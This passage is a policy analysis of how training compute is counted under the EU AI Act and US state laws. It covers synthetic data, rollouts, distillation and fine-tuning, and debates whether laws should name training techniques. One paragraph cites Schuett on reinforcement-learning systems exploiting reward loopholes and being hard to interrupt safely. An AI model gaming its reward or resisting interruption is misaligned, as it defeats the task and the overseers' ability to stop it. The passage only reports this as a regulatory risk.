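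All three sets of guidance exclude experiments. The European Commission reasons that experiments improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", while Erben and colleagues compare them to general progress in the field. The EU AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, relied partly on timing and excluded test runs and other research before the main pretraining run. In the final text, the criterion is instead how the work contributed to the model. This makes it somewhat unclear whether the exclusion covers experiments in which AI agents, rather than people, learn the lessons and apply them.

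An abandoned training run doesn't count, for the same reason an experiment doesn't. But if the developer later resumes from weights saved during that run, the compute used to produce those weights counts. Failed data generation is treated less consistently. A developer that keeps one sample in a thousand from a poor batch has to count the compute for the whole batch, while one that discards everything from a failed experiment counts none of it.

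Evaluation does not count as training compute because it measures what a model can do without making it more capable. The same applies to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The exemption covers only "purely diagnostic" work, so it probably wouldn't apply if the developer later trained the model on the test transcripts.

**Teacher and reward models** raise the question of how far back to count compute. A teacher's outputs become training material for another model, and a reward model scores attempts during reinforcement learning. The Commission excludes the compute used to train either. Erben and colleagues explain that including it would be hard because nobody can reliably measure how much of a teacher's training improved the student. UltraFeedback, a data set for training models on preferences, drew on 17 models, many from companies that hadn't disclosed their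 compute.

The compute used to run these models can still count. A teacher's private outputs are synthetic data under the Commission's rule, so generating them counts. Scoring rollouts probably counts too, since the scores determine how the weights change. Running the scoring model in *Thomson* would then add to the total, even though training it would not.

Counting methods can differ most on merged models. Suppose a developer combines ten separately trained models, each made with 10^25 FLOP, into a network that sends each token through only some of its parts. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest model, 10^25 FLOP. They argue that combining models this way mostly draws on abilities the models already have. The European Commission counts the compute behind all the weights, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues concede that their method could let a developer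 hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

### Where the industry's guidance differs

The Frontier Model Forum agrees with the Commission on several technical points. Both count every operation equally, however many digits of precision the chip uses. Both exclude recomputation, which is calculating an intermediate result again instead of storing it. Recomputation saves memory but doesn't make the model more capable.

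The Forum does not settle how to count synthetic data and rollouts, the two items most likely to matter for a model near a threshold. Its advice on combined systems is clearer. If developers join separately trained models and then train them further together, all the compute counts toward one model's total. A chat model and a safety filter that are never trained together count as two models, each with its own total.

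The Forum also proposes that when several versions of the same base model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best one in a given period, such as six months. Orrick notes that the EU guidelines instead treat later development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a new version doesn't become a separate model with a new compute total.

The Forum accepts simplifications that together change the compute total by less than 5 percent. The EU AI Office's April draft used the same figure, but the Commission's final guidelines allow a 30 percent margin. The two limits cover different things, since a developer can use a nearly exact formula and still have to guess how many tokens an outside supplier generated.

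### A worked count

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 10^11 active parameters, partly on data from a teacher model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters. By the rules of thumb given earlier, training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, and generation takes 2.

| Step | Tokens | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Running total (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.2 × 10^13 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
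| Reinforcement learning updates | 2.5 × 10^12 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| Generating rollouts | 10^13 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| Teacher generating synthetic data | 5 × 10^12 | 4.0 | 14.7 |

The EU's threshold is 10 on this scale. If the synthetic data doesn't count, perhaps because the developer has published it, the model exceeds the threshold only if the rollouts count. The total is 8.7 without them and 10.7 with them. If the synthetic data is private, the model exceeds the threshold under the Commission's rule even without the rollouts, with a total of 12.7.

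The total also depends on whether discarded rollouts count. The developer generated four rollout tokens for every one it used in an update. Counting only the tokens it used would reduce the rollout figure from 2.0 to 0.5 and the total without synthetic data to 9.2, which is below the threshold. The Commission's example of keeping 10 samples out of 100 suggests that all the rollouts should count.

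Erben and colleagues would exclude the teacher's reusable data and arrive at 10.7. The rollouts make up just under 19 percent of that figure, so the developer could try to use the 20 percent allowance to keep them out of its detailed accounts. It is unclear whether they would then also drop out of the total, and the model is above the threshold only if they are counted. Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, the total could be anywhere from 8.7 to 14.7.

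The Commission's 30 percent error margin can matter as much as the choice of rule. A developer whose true total was 10.7 could in good faith report 8.3, which is below the threshold, because the true total is within 30 percent of that estimate. If the true total were 14.7, the lowest acceptable report would be about 11.3, which is still over the threshold.

The choice of measurement method adds further uncertainty. Erben and colleagues compared 23 estimates and found that counts based on parameters and tokens, as in this example, differed from counts based on chip use by a factor of 1.4 on average. They therefore want developers to use both methods and take the geometric mean of the two results, which is the square root of their product.

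Their annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which looks like a slip but can change the outcome. If the two methods gave 8.5 and 11.9, the geometric mean would be 10.06 and the harmonic mean 9.92. Another drawback of chip records is that they show how much work the chips did but not what it was for. If rollouts and weight updates run on the same chips, a developer can't easily separate them afterwards.

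*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a much broader rule, which would count all the computations that could have changed a model's output, including data preparation, and stop tracing back only where a person made a significant change to the input. This would include the teacher's own training. If the teacher had also been trained on 1.2 × 10^13 tokens, another invented figure, its training would have taken 28.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student's total would rise to 43.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have fewer ways to hide compute, but anyone who used another company's model as a teacher would have to guess that model's training compute, the largest number in the total.

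Similar questions arise under the American state laws, which set a higher threshold. If every figure in the example were ten times larger, the total would be 8.7 × 10^25 without rollouts, below California's threshold of 10^26, and 1.07 × 10^26 with them, above it. SB 53 names reinforcement learning, so rollouts probably count as part of it. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate the teacher's data counts, because generating that data is arguably neither part of the "original training run" nor a later modification of the model.

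### The dispute over synthetic data

During the EU's consultation, industry asked the Commission not to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that this compute has no direct connection to what ends up in the final training mixture. It adds that developers rarely use an entire synthetic data set, and that isolating the compute behind the part they keep is "technically infeasible".

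The Commission avoids much of this difficulty by counting the whole generation job, including rejected samples. A developer therefore doesn't need to trace each surviving sentence to the computation that produced it. The rule is less clear when a company makes one large data set and uses different parts of it for several models, because the Commission gives no method for dividing the compute among them.

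The claim of infeasibility also seems too strong for data that a company generates itself. *It's All Training* separates the compute used for its final data set from the compute used for exploratory work. The project was small, and a large company with many teams would find this harder. Still, the position paper that claims infeasibility also describes compute as "readily trackable" because developers already need the figures to estimate energy use, which weakens that claim.

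Erben and colleagues have a better argument for excluding synthetic data generation. Synthetic data keeps its value after one model has been trained on it, and a developer can store it, sell it or train another model on it. A company that buys a data set may not know how much compute went into it, or even that a model wrote it. Two companies could train on the same text and report different compute totals just because one had generated it in-house. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendation conflicts with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation as something to count.

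The reply is that leaving this compute out would encourage developers to shift work into it. In the worked example, the developer could replace the rollouts with solutions written by the teacher and train the model on those. Each teacher token would take four times as much compute to generate as a rollout token, but none of that compute would count, so the counted total would fall from 10.7 to 8.7. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that companies have done it. But Erben and colleagues themselves warn that any fixed definition rewards methods that satisfy its wording and defeat its purpose.

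The EU's threshold should count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even though the totals will be rougher. Some error is tolerable because the threshold triggers supervision rather than a ban, but exempting such a large part of development would soon make the total misleading. For data from outside suppliers, the EU AI Office's draft proposed a sensible compromise that would let developers use reasonable estimates when they couldn't obtain exact figures, provided they documented their method.

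## The argument over precise and broad definitions

The EU's rules on counting compute name synthetic data but cover rollouts only through a general phrase. Naming an item makes it clearer how the rules treat it, while a general phrase can cover methods nobody had thought of when officials wrote it. Lawmakers face the same choice when they define what a whole law regulates.

### The case for naming techniques

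The argument for technique-specific categories starts from the claim that different training methods go wrong in different ways. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, links three problems to reinforcement learning. The system may damage things that its reward leaves out, it may exploit a loophole that earns the reward without doing the task, and its developers may struggle to ensure that people can always interrupt it safely. The typical problem with supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, is that it can reproduce discrimination in those examples.

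The next step in the argument is that legal duties should match risk. In the EU this is a constitutional requirement, since the Treaty on European Union forbids measures that go further than their objectives require. If both claims are true, a single label seems a poor way to assign duties. A company that only pretrains a model would owe duties meant for systems that learn by trial and error, while a short reinforcement learning run that added a dangerous skill could stay below any threshold meant for large models.

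The claim about risk is true, but it isn't enough to support the argument. A program that plays board games and an agent with access to a bank's servers may both have been trained with reinforcement learning, and Schuett accepts that game-playing systems need no regulation. The danger also depends on the starting model, the tasks it was trained on and what it can access when running. Lawmakers could still use the training method as a rough sign of risk, as they already use compute. But they would need evidence that it helps them predict risk better than a model's compute and test results alone.

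A law can match duties to risk without creating a separate legal category for each training method. It can cover all frontier models and require every developer to assess the risks of its own training. Only companies that used reinforcement learning would then need to check for exploited rewards. The weakness is that companies would choose their own tests, whereas a law that named the technique could also require a specific test.

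Critics are right that small, dangerous runs can escape a broad rule, but this happens because the rule relies on one compute total, not because its label is broad. The EU can classify a model on its own assessment, so it can cover a small model without naming any technique. Supporters of naming techniques can reply that officials must notice such a model first, while a duty attached to reinforcement learning would make the developer notify them. This is probably their best argument, because the notice would arrive before anyone could measure the finished model. It would also produce a lot of notices, since developers may use reinforcement learning many times for one model. The K2 Team, for example, ran it separately in five fields.

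### The case for broad labels

Defenders of broad labels first argue that training methods change quickly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and the EU's legislators adopted it in June 2024, and the mix of training methods has changed since the Act was drafted. Sun and colleagues add that terms written for older kinds of AI already describe modern systems poorly. Even the word "model" once implied a representation of something in the outside world, and it is hard to say what a fine-tuned chatbot represents.

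However, the names of the main techniques have lasted better than this argument suggests. Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation were all established terms before 2021. Since then, developers have changed how much they use each technique and how they combine them. A 2021 definition of reinforcement learning would still describe what the K2 Team did, but a compute limit set for it that year would probably be far too low or too high now. A technique-specific law is therefore likely to become outdated mainly because of its numbers, and the numbers in broad laws become outdated too.

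The other argument against technique-specific definitions is that developers will move to whatever the law leaves out. They could change their method or give the same method a new name. Changing the method means worse results if the regulated one works best, while renaming it takes almost no effort. A company that generated rollouts in large batches and called them a data set would be partly changing the method and partly renaming it. A law that names techniques is therefore easiest to evade where one technique blends into another, and every technique it treats separately adds another such boundary.

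Broad labels also have gaps. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a "mixture of agents", in which researchers connected six openly available language models so that each could draw on the others' answers. The combination beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, on a test that estimates which answers people would prefer. That result is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, but each of the six models had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and the gain came from connecting them, so a compute threshold and a list of training methods would both have missed it.

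### What exactness costs

Legal scholars were debating how precise rules should be long before anyone proposed an AI law. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) divides precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning for the people who must follow it. It is accessible if they can apply it to a real case without too much effort. It is congruent if it produces the results its authors wanted.

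Diver's main example is the retirement of airline pilots. One rule would ground every pilot at 60, which is clear but removes many safe pilots and may keep some unsafe ones. Another would ground any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", which states the purpose but leaves people to disagree about what it means. A third would use tables of age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and other measurements, which might sort pilots accurately but would be hard to use.

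A threshold of 10^26 operations resembles the age limit. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues defend compute on similar grounds, because developers can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards. Since compute measures risk imperfectly, they recommend it only as a filter for closer examination. A law with separate limits for pretraining, reinforcement learning and distillation would be more like the tables. It might fit the risk better, but someone would have to assign each part of a training project to a method before looking up the limit.

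The tables also have to contain the right numbers. Diver warns that making a rule clearer may replace errors of misapplication, where officials apply a vague rule wrongly, with errors of misspecification, where the rule itself is wrong. This is a real danger for AI because nobody has good evidence for where to set a separate limit on reinforcement learning compute.

Diver thinks the right degree of precision varies from law to law. Clear rules matter most when a law forbids harmful conduct that people can easily hide. Licensing can rely more on judgment, because officials have to predict how a large and complicated activity will turn out. By this reasoning, a ban on pretraining beyond some point should be exact, while a decision on whether a company may release a model could rest on a broader test. Diver also expects legislatures to favour vague wording, because their members can agree on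 it without settling the details. That may be why the EU's legislators left "significant generality" undefined and the Commission later had to supply a number.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs. A rule, in his sense, has its content fixed before people act, while a standard gets much of its content afterwards, when a court or regulator applies it. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and enforce. A rule is therefore worth writing if enough similar cases will come up:

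number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule

To take invented figures, if exact limits for each training method cost $5 million more to research and write than a general standard, but save $50,000 in legal and technical work per case, they pay for themselves after 100 cases. Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above the EU's threshold. If each model is one case, the general standard is cheaper.

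The number of cases depends on what the law classifies. If every fine-tuning or reinforcement learning run is a separate case, a dozen developers could quickly produce more than 100. But then the effort of drafting the law would be justified only by classification work that the law itself created and a single compute total would have avoided. Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule fixed in advance can be one number or a long table, so his argument for exact rules does not by itself support naming techniques.

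The small number of frontier developers weakens the case for detailed rules in another way, because a regulator can get to know each company and examine its plans individually. But if regulators develop a standard by watching a few large companies, those companies can influence it. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, show in an economic model that firms that are large relative to their market will act strategically to shape the eventual standard. For example, if a regulator planned to judge reinforcement learning safeguards by common industry practice, each leading developer would have a reason to keep its own safeguards modest.

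In their model, this tactic does not work against a rule fixed beforehand, though real companies can still lobby while officials are writing the rule, as they did over synthetic data. Kotowski and his co-authors also find that standards become less attractive when firms that guess wrong must pay heavily to adjust, and repeating a large training run with different safeguards would be very expensive. A standard also comes too late if its content only becomes clear after an irreversible accident. The small number of companies is therefore a reason to supervise them individually, but because mistakes can be expensive or irreversible, there is also a case for settling at least the main duties in advance.

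### Schuett's test for a good definition

Schuett judges definitions by six criteria, most of which he derives from EU and US legal principles. A definition should not be overinclusive or underinclusive, and it should be precise, understandable to non-experts, possible to apply with the information people usually have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. He finds that the term "artificial intelligence" fails the most important of these criteria, and proposes that lawmakers define the scope of a law by the sources of the risk they want to reduce. He groups these sources into technical approaches (how a system is made), applications (what people use it for) and capabilities (what it can do).

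His verdicts on whether each kind of definition meets the criteria are:

| Criterion | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids covering too much | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids missing risky cases | No | No | No |
| Precise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

No single kind of definition covers all the risky cases, so Schuett recommends combining several. His example is a law covering systems that use supervised learning for facial recognition in law enforcement. Combining conditions reduces overinclusion, but each added condition can also exclude risky systems. A police system that learned to recognise faces without labelled examples would fall outside this law, although it could threaten privacy just as much. Lawmakers could instead cover any system that meets at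 least one of the conditions, but the law would then again cover many harmless systems.

Schuett's view that technical approaches are precise and practicable now looks too generous. He considers it easy to tell whether a system uses a given approach. That is often true of modern language models, but not very useful, because most leading models go through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A category such as "models that use reinforcement learning" would include nearly all of them. A named technique can still distinguish one training run from another, but regulators must then deal with the unclear boundaries around mid-training and rollouts.

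### The list the EU dropped

The EU tried to define AI by technique in its 2021 draft regulation, which covered software that used any approach listed in Annex I: machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning; approaches based on logic and stored knowledge; and statistical, search and optimisation methods. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (Glauner, 2021) quotes the annex in full.

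Glauner, who opposed any general AI law, objected that the definition would count any program that computed an average as AI. He also pointed out that the draft covered only software, so it would exclude an AI system built entirely in hardware.

His first objection is right about the wording but overstates the burden. As Schuett points out in a version of his paper that discusses the draft, the main duties depended on a separate list of high-risk uses. The draft would have imposed almost no duties on a program that averaged numbers unless someone used it for, say, recruitment. Schuett himself objected that a recruitment system using simple statistics would face the same duties as one using supervised learning.

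On 6 December 2022 the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, narrowed the definition to machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). Its text let the Commission specify the technical elements of the logic and knowledge approaches later, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022).

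The final Act dropped the list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Machine learning and logic-based approaches appear only as examples in the preamble. The new definition is more general, and it left people unsure what "infers" excludes. In February 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that rule out some very simple systems, including one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. This mostly excludes Glauner's averages, but the guidelines are not binding.

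Annex I failed because it covered too much, not because its list of techniques went out of date. Its term "machine learning" would have covered ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The list of high-risk uses did go out of date, since a general chatbot has no fixed use, and the legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The failure of Annex I is good evidence against very wide lists of techniques, but it provides little evidence about a narrow list, such as one limited to reinforcement learning on large models.

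### China's named algorithms

China has separate rules for particular kinds of algorithm. Its regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, list five types: algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results, or make scheduling decisions such as which driver gets a delivery. The Chinese text ends the list with a word meaning "and so on".

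Rules on "deep synthesis" took effect in January 2023. They cover the use of deep learning, virtual reality and other generative algorithms to produce text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The definition lists examples ranging from face-swapping to automated dialogue, introduced by the words "including but not limited to". Regulators adopted the rules a few days before ChatGPT appeared, but the definition was already broad enough to include chatbots.

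China's regulators wrote new rules for generative AI services even though their deep synthesis rules already covered the technology. They released a draft in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. The deep synthesis rules concentrated on forged and misleading media, while the new measures dealt more with training data and the content of answers. Naming the technology in the earlier rules had tied the category to duties that suited an earlier problem.

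China could add rules this quickly because government agencies issued them without waiting for the national legislature. But the rules overlap, so one chatbot provider may have to comply with all three sets. A legislature that takes three years to pass a law couldn't copy this approach without delegating much of the work to an agency. China's categories also mostly describe what an algorithm does for its users rather than how a company trained it, so they are only indirect evidence about rules for training methods.

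### Drugs and their near-copies

American drug law is a better test of whether people will evade an exact list. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 listed substances by name in schedules. By the early 1980s, underground chemists were making small changes to fentanyl and other drugs and selling the new versions, which were not on any schedule. Congress first let the government add substances faster in an emergency, and in 1986 it passed a law on "controlled substance analogues".

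That law applies to a substance whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two strictest schedules. The substance must also have a similar or stronger effect, or the seller must represent or intend it to have one. If such a substance is meant for human consumption, the law treats it like a drug in the strictest schedule. The law covered new molecules without anyone having to name them, but it gave people much less warning of what was illegal.

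Defendants attacked the Federal Analogue Act as too vague. In 1992 a federal court in Colorado agreed in a case about the substance AET, partly because chemists had no agreed way to measure similarity. Most other courts upheld the law. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it an analogue. The Court said this requirement reduced the law's vagueness.

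Legislators could copy the clause in an AI law by covering any training method "substantially similar" to reinforcement learning, but they would have to specify what kind of similarity matters. Tülu's training on graded pairs of answers differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, but it also makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Experts could disagree about whether the two methods are substantially similar, as chemists disagreed about AET.

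The comparison also makes the argument about avoidance look stronger than it is. Changing a molecule was cheap, and the sellers were numerous and hard to find. Frontier developers are few and well known, and they could lose their place in the market by giving up a successful training method. They can also ask a regulator how a rule applies before they begin.

The government later adopted a more exact rule for fentanyl. A temporary order in 2018, which Congress made permanent in 2025, covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five specified kinds of chemical change. Lawmakers could also define a training technique by what it does. The definition "adjusting a model's weights according to scores given to its own outputs" would cover reinforcement learning, whatever developers called it, and probably at least part of Tülu's training too. Developers could still avoid the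 rule by inventing a method that the definition doesn't cover.

### Drafting devices between the extremes

Lawmakers can use approaches that fall between a closed list and a single broad phrase. Most AI laws already do this, though each approach makes the law somewhat less certain.

**Open-ended lists** name the main techniques and add a general phrase. SB 53, for example, lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then adds "other material modifications". Developers know that the named methods count, but they have to guess about the rest. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind. That reading would help a developer that wanted to exclude the compute behind data produced by a teacher model.

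The words "including but not limited to" make that narrow reading harder. They show that the examples don't exhaust the category but don't set its limits, so a court has to find those in the general term that comes before. Diver similarly argues that listing factors such as a pilot's age, health and experience adds little clarity to a vague test unless the rule also explains how much each one matters.

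An **anti-avoidance clause** lets a regulator disregard arrangements whose main purpose is to escape the law. Tax laws often contain one. In an AI law, it could apply to a company that divided one training run between two subsidiaries so that each stayed below the threshold. Companies would gain nothing by renaming a method, but whether the law applied would depend on their motives. A developer that generated rollouts in batches to make better use of its chips couldn't be sure that a regulator would believe that was the reason. A narrower clause could require companies to add linked runs together. That would be easier to follow, but it would only stop companies from avoiding the threshold by splitting runs.

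**Delegated updating** lets an agency change part of a law without returning to the legislature. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, which Harned quotes, requires the Commission to amend the compute thresholds and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary. Pistillo and colleagues consider such a mechanism essential for a compute threshold, because better algorithms can reduce the compute an advanced model needs.

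Delegated updating can leave a precise threshold uncertain over the life of a model. A company might plan a training run below the threshold, only for the threshold to fall before the run ends. The EU's procedure gives some warning, since the European Parliament and the Council have at least three months to object to a change. Lawmakers could also apply each new threshold only to runs that start after it takes effect, but the old threshold would then still apply to any dangerous model already in training.

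The law can also limit how an agency updates a definition. The 2021 draft allowed the Commission to amend Annex I, but only on the basis of similarity to the techniques already listed. That would have helped the Commission cover a new form of machine learning, but it offered no obvious way to address the main complaint, that the list already covered too much ordinary software.

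## Models built from other models

A compute threshold is easiest to apply when one company makes one model in one training run. Many developers instead start from an existing model, so much of the computation behind their product happened earlier, sometimes at another company. A regulator who ignores that earlier computation will underestimate how much went into the new model, but counting all of it may mean treating a two-person start-up as a frontier developer.

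What carries over from the old model depends on the method:

| Method | What the new model inherits | What the new compute pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All of the original's weights | Further training on a smaller, chosen set of data |
| Distillation | The outputs of a "teacher" model, and sometimes weights too | Generating the outputs and training a "student" on them |
| Reuse of components | The weights of one trained part, such as the part that processes images | Training the rest and fitting the parts together |
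| Model expansion | A smaller model's weights and some of its structure | Training the larger network that now contains them |

A fine-tuned model's total compute is the original model's total plus the compute used for fine-tuning, but whoever does the fine-tuning may not know the original total. Distillation is harder to deal with because the EU's counting rules leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so a student can come close to its teacher's ability with a much lower compute figure. When a developer reuses components, adding up their compute can overstate the combined model's capability, since compute spent on learning to read images doesn't necessarily make the attached language model better at chemistry. When a developer expands a small model into a larger one, a regulator can easily add the small model's compute, but no total includes the compute the developer saved by starting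 from it.

### Proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined these gaps in the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and California's vetoed SB 1047. The order is no longer in force, but its threshold of 10^26 operations remains in the state laws, so the American proposals could still be applied there.

A developer could keep a first training run below the threshold and then add a lot of fine-tuning. The executive order didn't make clear whether the fine-tuning compute counted. SB 1047 would have counted it only if the starting model was already over the threshold, so it would have missed models that started below the threshold and reached it through fine-tuning.

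Pistillo and Villalobos thought it impractical to count all fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone. To separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining labeled as fine-tuning, they looked for the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model's general performance.

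They started from the loss, which is a model's average prediction error. In the data they used, the loss varied by about 1 percent by chance, so an improvement of about 2 percent would be statistically convincing. They then assumed that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15:

required compute ÷ original compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This gives an increase of 14.4 percent, rounded up to 15. Fine-tuning would count toward the threshold once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute, whether in one run or several.

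The derivation treats the whole loss as removable by adding compute. But the exponent comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), whose loss formula includes a floor of 1.69 that no amount of compute can get below. The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for that study's main model, so only 0.25 is removable. Cutting the total loss by 2 percent means cutting the removable part by about 16 percent, which would take roughly three times the compute. As a sign of general improvement, 15 percent therefore looks too low.

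The proposal is also more lenient than the laws that followed. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with 1.2 × 10^25. The fine-tuning is 13 percent of the original, so under the proposal it wouldn't count and the model would stay below 10^26. SB 53 has no minimum for counting fine-tuning, so the total is 1.02 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

**Reuse** is the paper's name for distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained agents help train a new one, which may outperform them. In reincarnation, a developer uses an earlier agent to shorten the training of the next. The savings vary a lot. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. A kickstarted agent needed nearly ten times fewer training steps. Reincarnation saved a factor of 10 to 15 when the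 aim was to match the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 when the aim was to beat it.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two fixes. Regulators could cover any student model whose teacher is above the compute threshold, regardless of how much compute the student itself used. Or they could lower the threshold for models built from other models, in proportion to the compute saved. If reuse cuts compute by a factor of ten, the threshold would fall to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

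The lower threshold is the weaker proposal. A tenfold reduction is near the top of the savings in the paper's evidence, so it would be too strict for a developer who had saved much less. It would also be hard to limit to particular developers, because pretraining data now normally includes text written by other models. Most developers would therefore be distilling in some sense, and the lower threshold would apply to nearly everyone. A rule based on the teacher's compute needs no estimate of savings, but somebody has to know that compute. The paper acknowledges that authorities would catch a teacher that was never released only if they check unreleased models.

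**Expansion** saved between 20 and 76 percent of compute in the studies the paper collects. If a method saves a fraction *s*, the equivalent threshold is

adjusted threshold = original threshold × (1 − *s*)

A 50 percent saving reduces 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^25, and a 76 percent saving reduces them to 2.4 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos propose 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 for a cautious regulator, with figures ten times lower in the EU. These numbers are not measurements of what a frontier developer would save, because the 76 percent came from an image model and several of the other results came from language models far smaller than today's.

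Counting the inherited compute doesn't solve this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* gives an example in which an expanded model matched a conventionally trained one with about half the compute, and training the small model it grew from took only 1 percent of the total. The European Commission counts the compute behind inherited weights, so a developer can't escape the EU threshold by splitting the work into a small model and a later expansion. But that count still leaves out the compute the developer saved by expanding a smaller model.

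The paper's fourth gap is extra computation when a model is in use, which can partly substitute for training.

### The EU's one-third test

The European Commission faced a different question, which was when a company that changes someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. The AI Act doesn't specify this. In its 2025 guidelines the European Commission answers that the modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it offers a number as an indication:

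compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The Commission made the threshold relative to the original model's compute so that it would treat large and small models alike. Training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a model with more parameters, and dividing by the original model's compute removes that effect. For ordinary training, the test therefore amounts to comparing token counts. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so a company would have to train it on about 11 trillion more to cross the threshold. The K2 Team's whole fine-tuning stage used about 2 percent as many tokens as its pretraining. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

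A modifier may not know the original's compute, since many companies don't publish it. If the modifier can't reasonably be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes one third of the relevant legal threshold:

| Original model | Modifier knows or can estimate its compute | Line for the modification |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 10^25 FLOP |
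| Systemic risk, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | No | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| No systemic risk, 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| No systemic risk, 6 × 10^24 FLOP | No | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

A company that modifies the first model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP becomes a provider only if it doesn't know the original model's training compute. The difference is much larger for the model without systemic risk, where a modifier who doesn't know the figure faces a threshold 60 times lower. This gives modifiers a good reason to ask for the number, but the developer who has it doesn't bear the burden of keeping it secret. The fallback can also be more lenient. If the Commission had classed a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP as a systemic risk on its own assessment, the threshold based on actual compute would be 2 × 10^24, which is lower than the fallback.

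For most models, a modifier that crosses the threshold becomes a provider with limited duties. It documents only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties.

Below the one-third line, responsibility seems to stay with the original provider, even though another company made the change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) draws this implication, but notes an exception when the modifier markets the model under its own name. The result can be awkward when a small modification pushes a model over the threshold for systemic risk. For example, if one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the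 modification is only 31 percent of the original. By the one-third test, the modifier doesn't become the provider, and the original provider may not know that the model has crossed the threshold. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide otherwise. The Commission's section on modifiers also doesn't address whether changes by different companies add up, whereas Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning in aggregate.

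The test does not apply to the original provider, whose later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, starting with the large pretraining run. An earlier draft was different, but Orrick points out that the final text applies the test only to "downstream actors". If the original company had added the 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP itself, that compute would have been added to the existing model's total, and the company would have had to notify the Commission when the total crossed 10^25.

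The Commission's reason is that developers distil, compress and merge their models repeatedly, and nobody could reliably identify where one model ends and another begins. The provider also has a continuing duty to assess systemic risk, so treating each result as a new model would add little. Modification by an outside company matters more, because the Commission thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change.

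This makes the treatment of distillation depend on who does it. If a provider distils its own systemic-risk model into a smaller one, the smaller model seems to count as part of the original's lifecycle, and the same duties apply. An outside company that trains a new student model on the same teacher's answers has arguably not modified the teacher, and its compute count would exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

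Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its weights, which can make it unclear who counts as the modifier. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a later FAQ in which operational control is similarly a factor, along with the degree of modification.

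### New York's distillation clause

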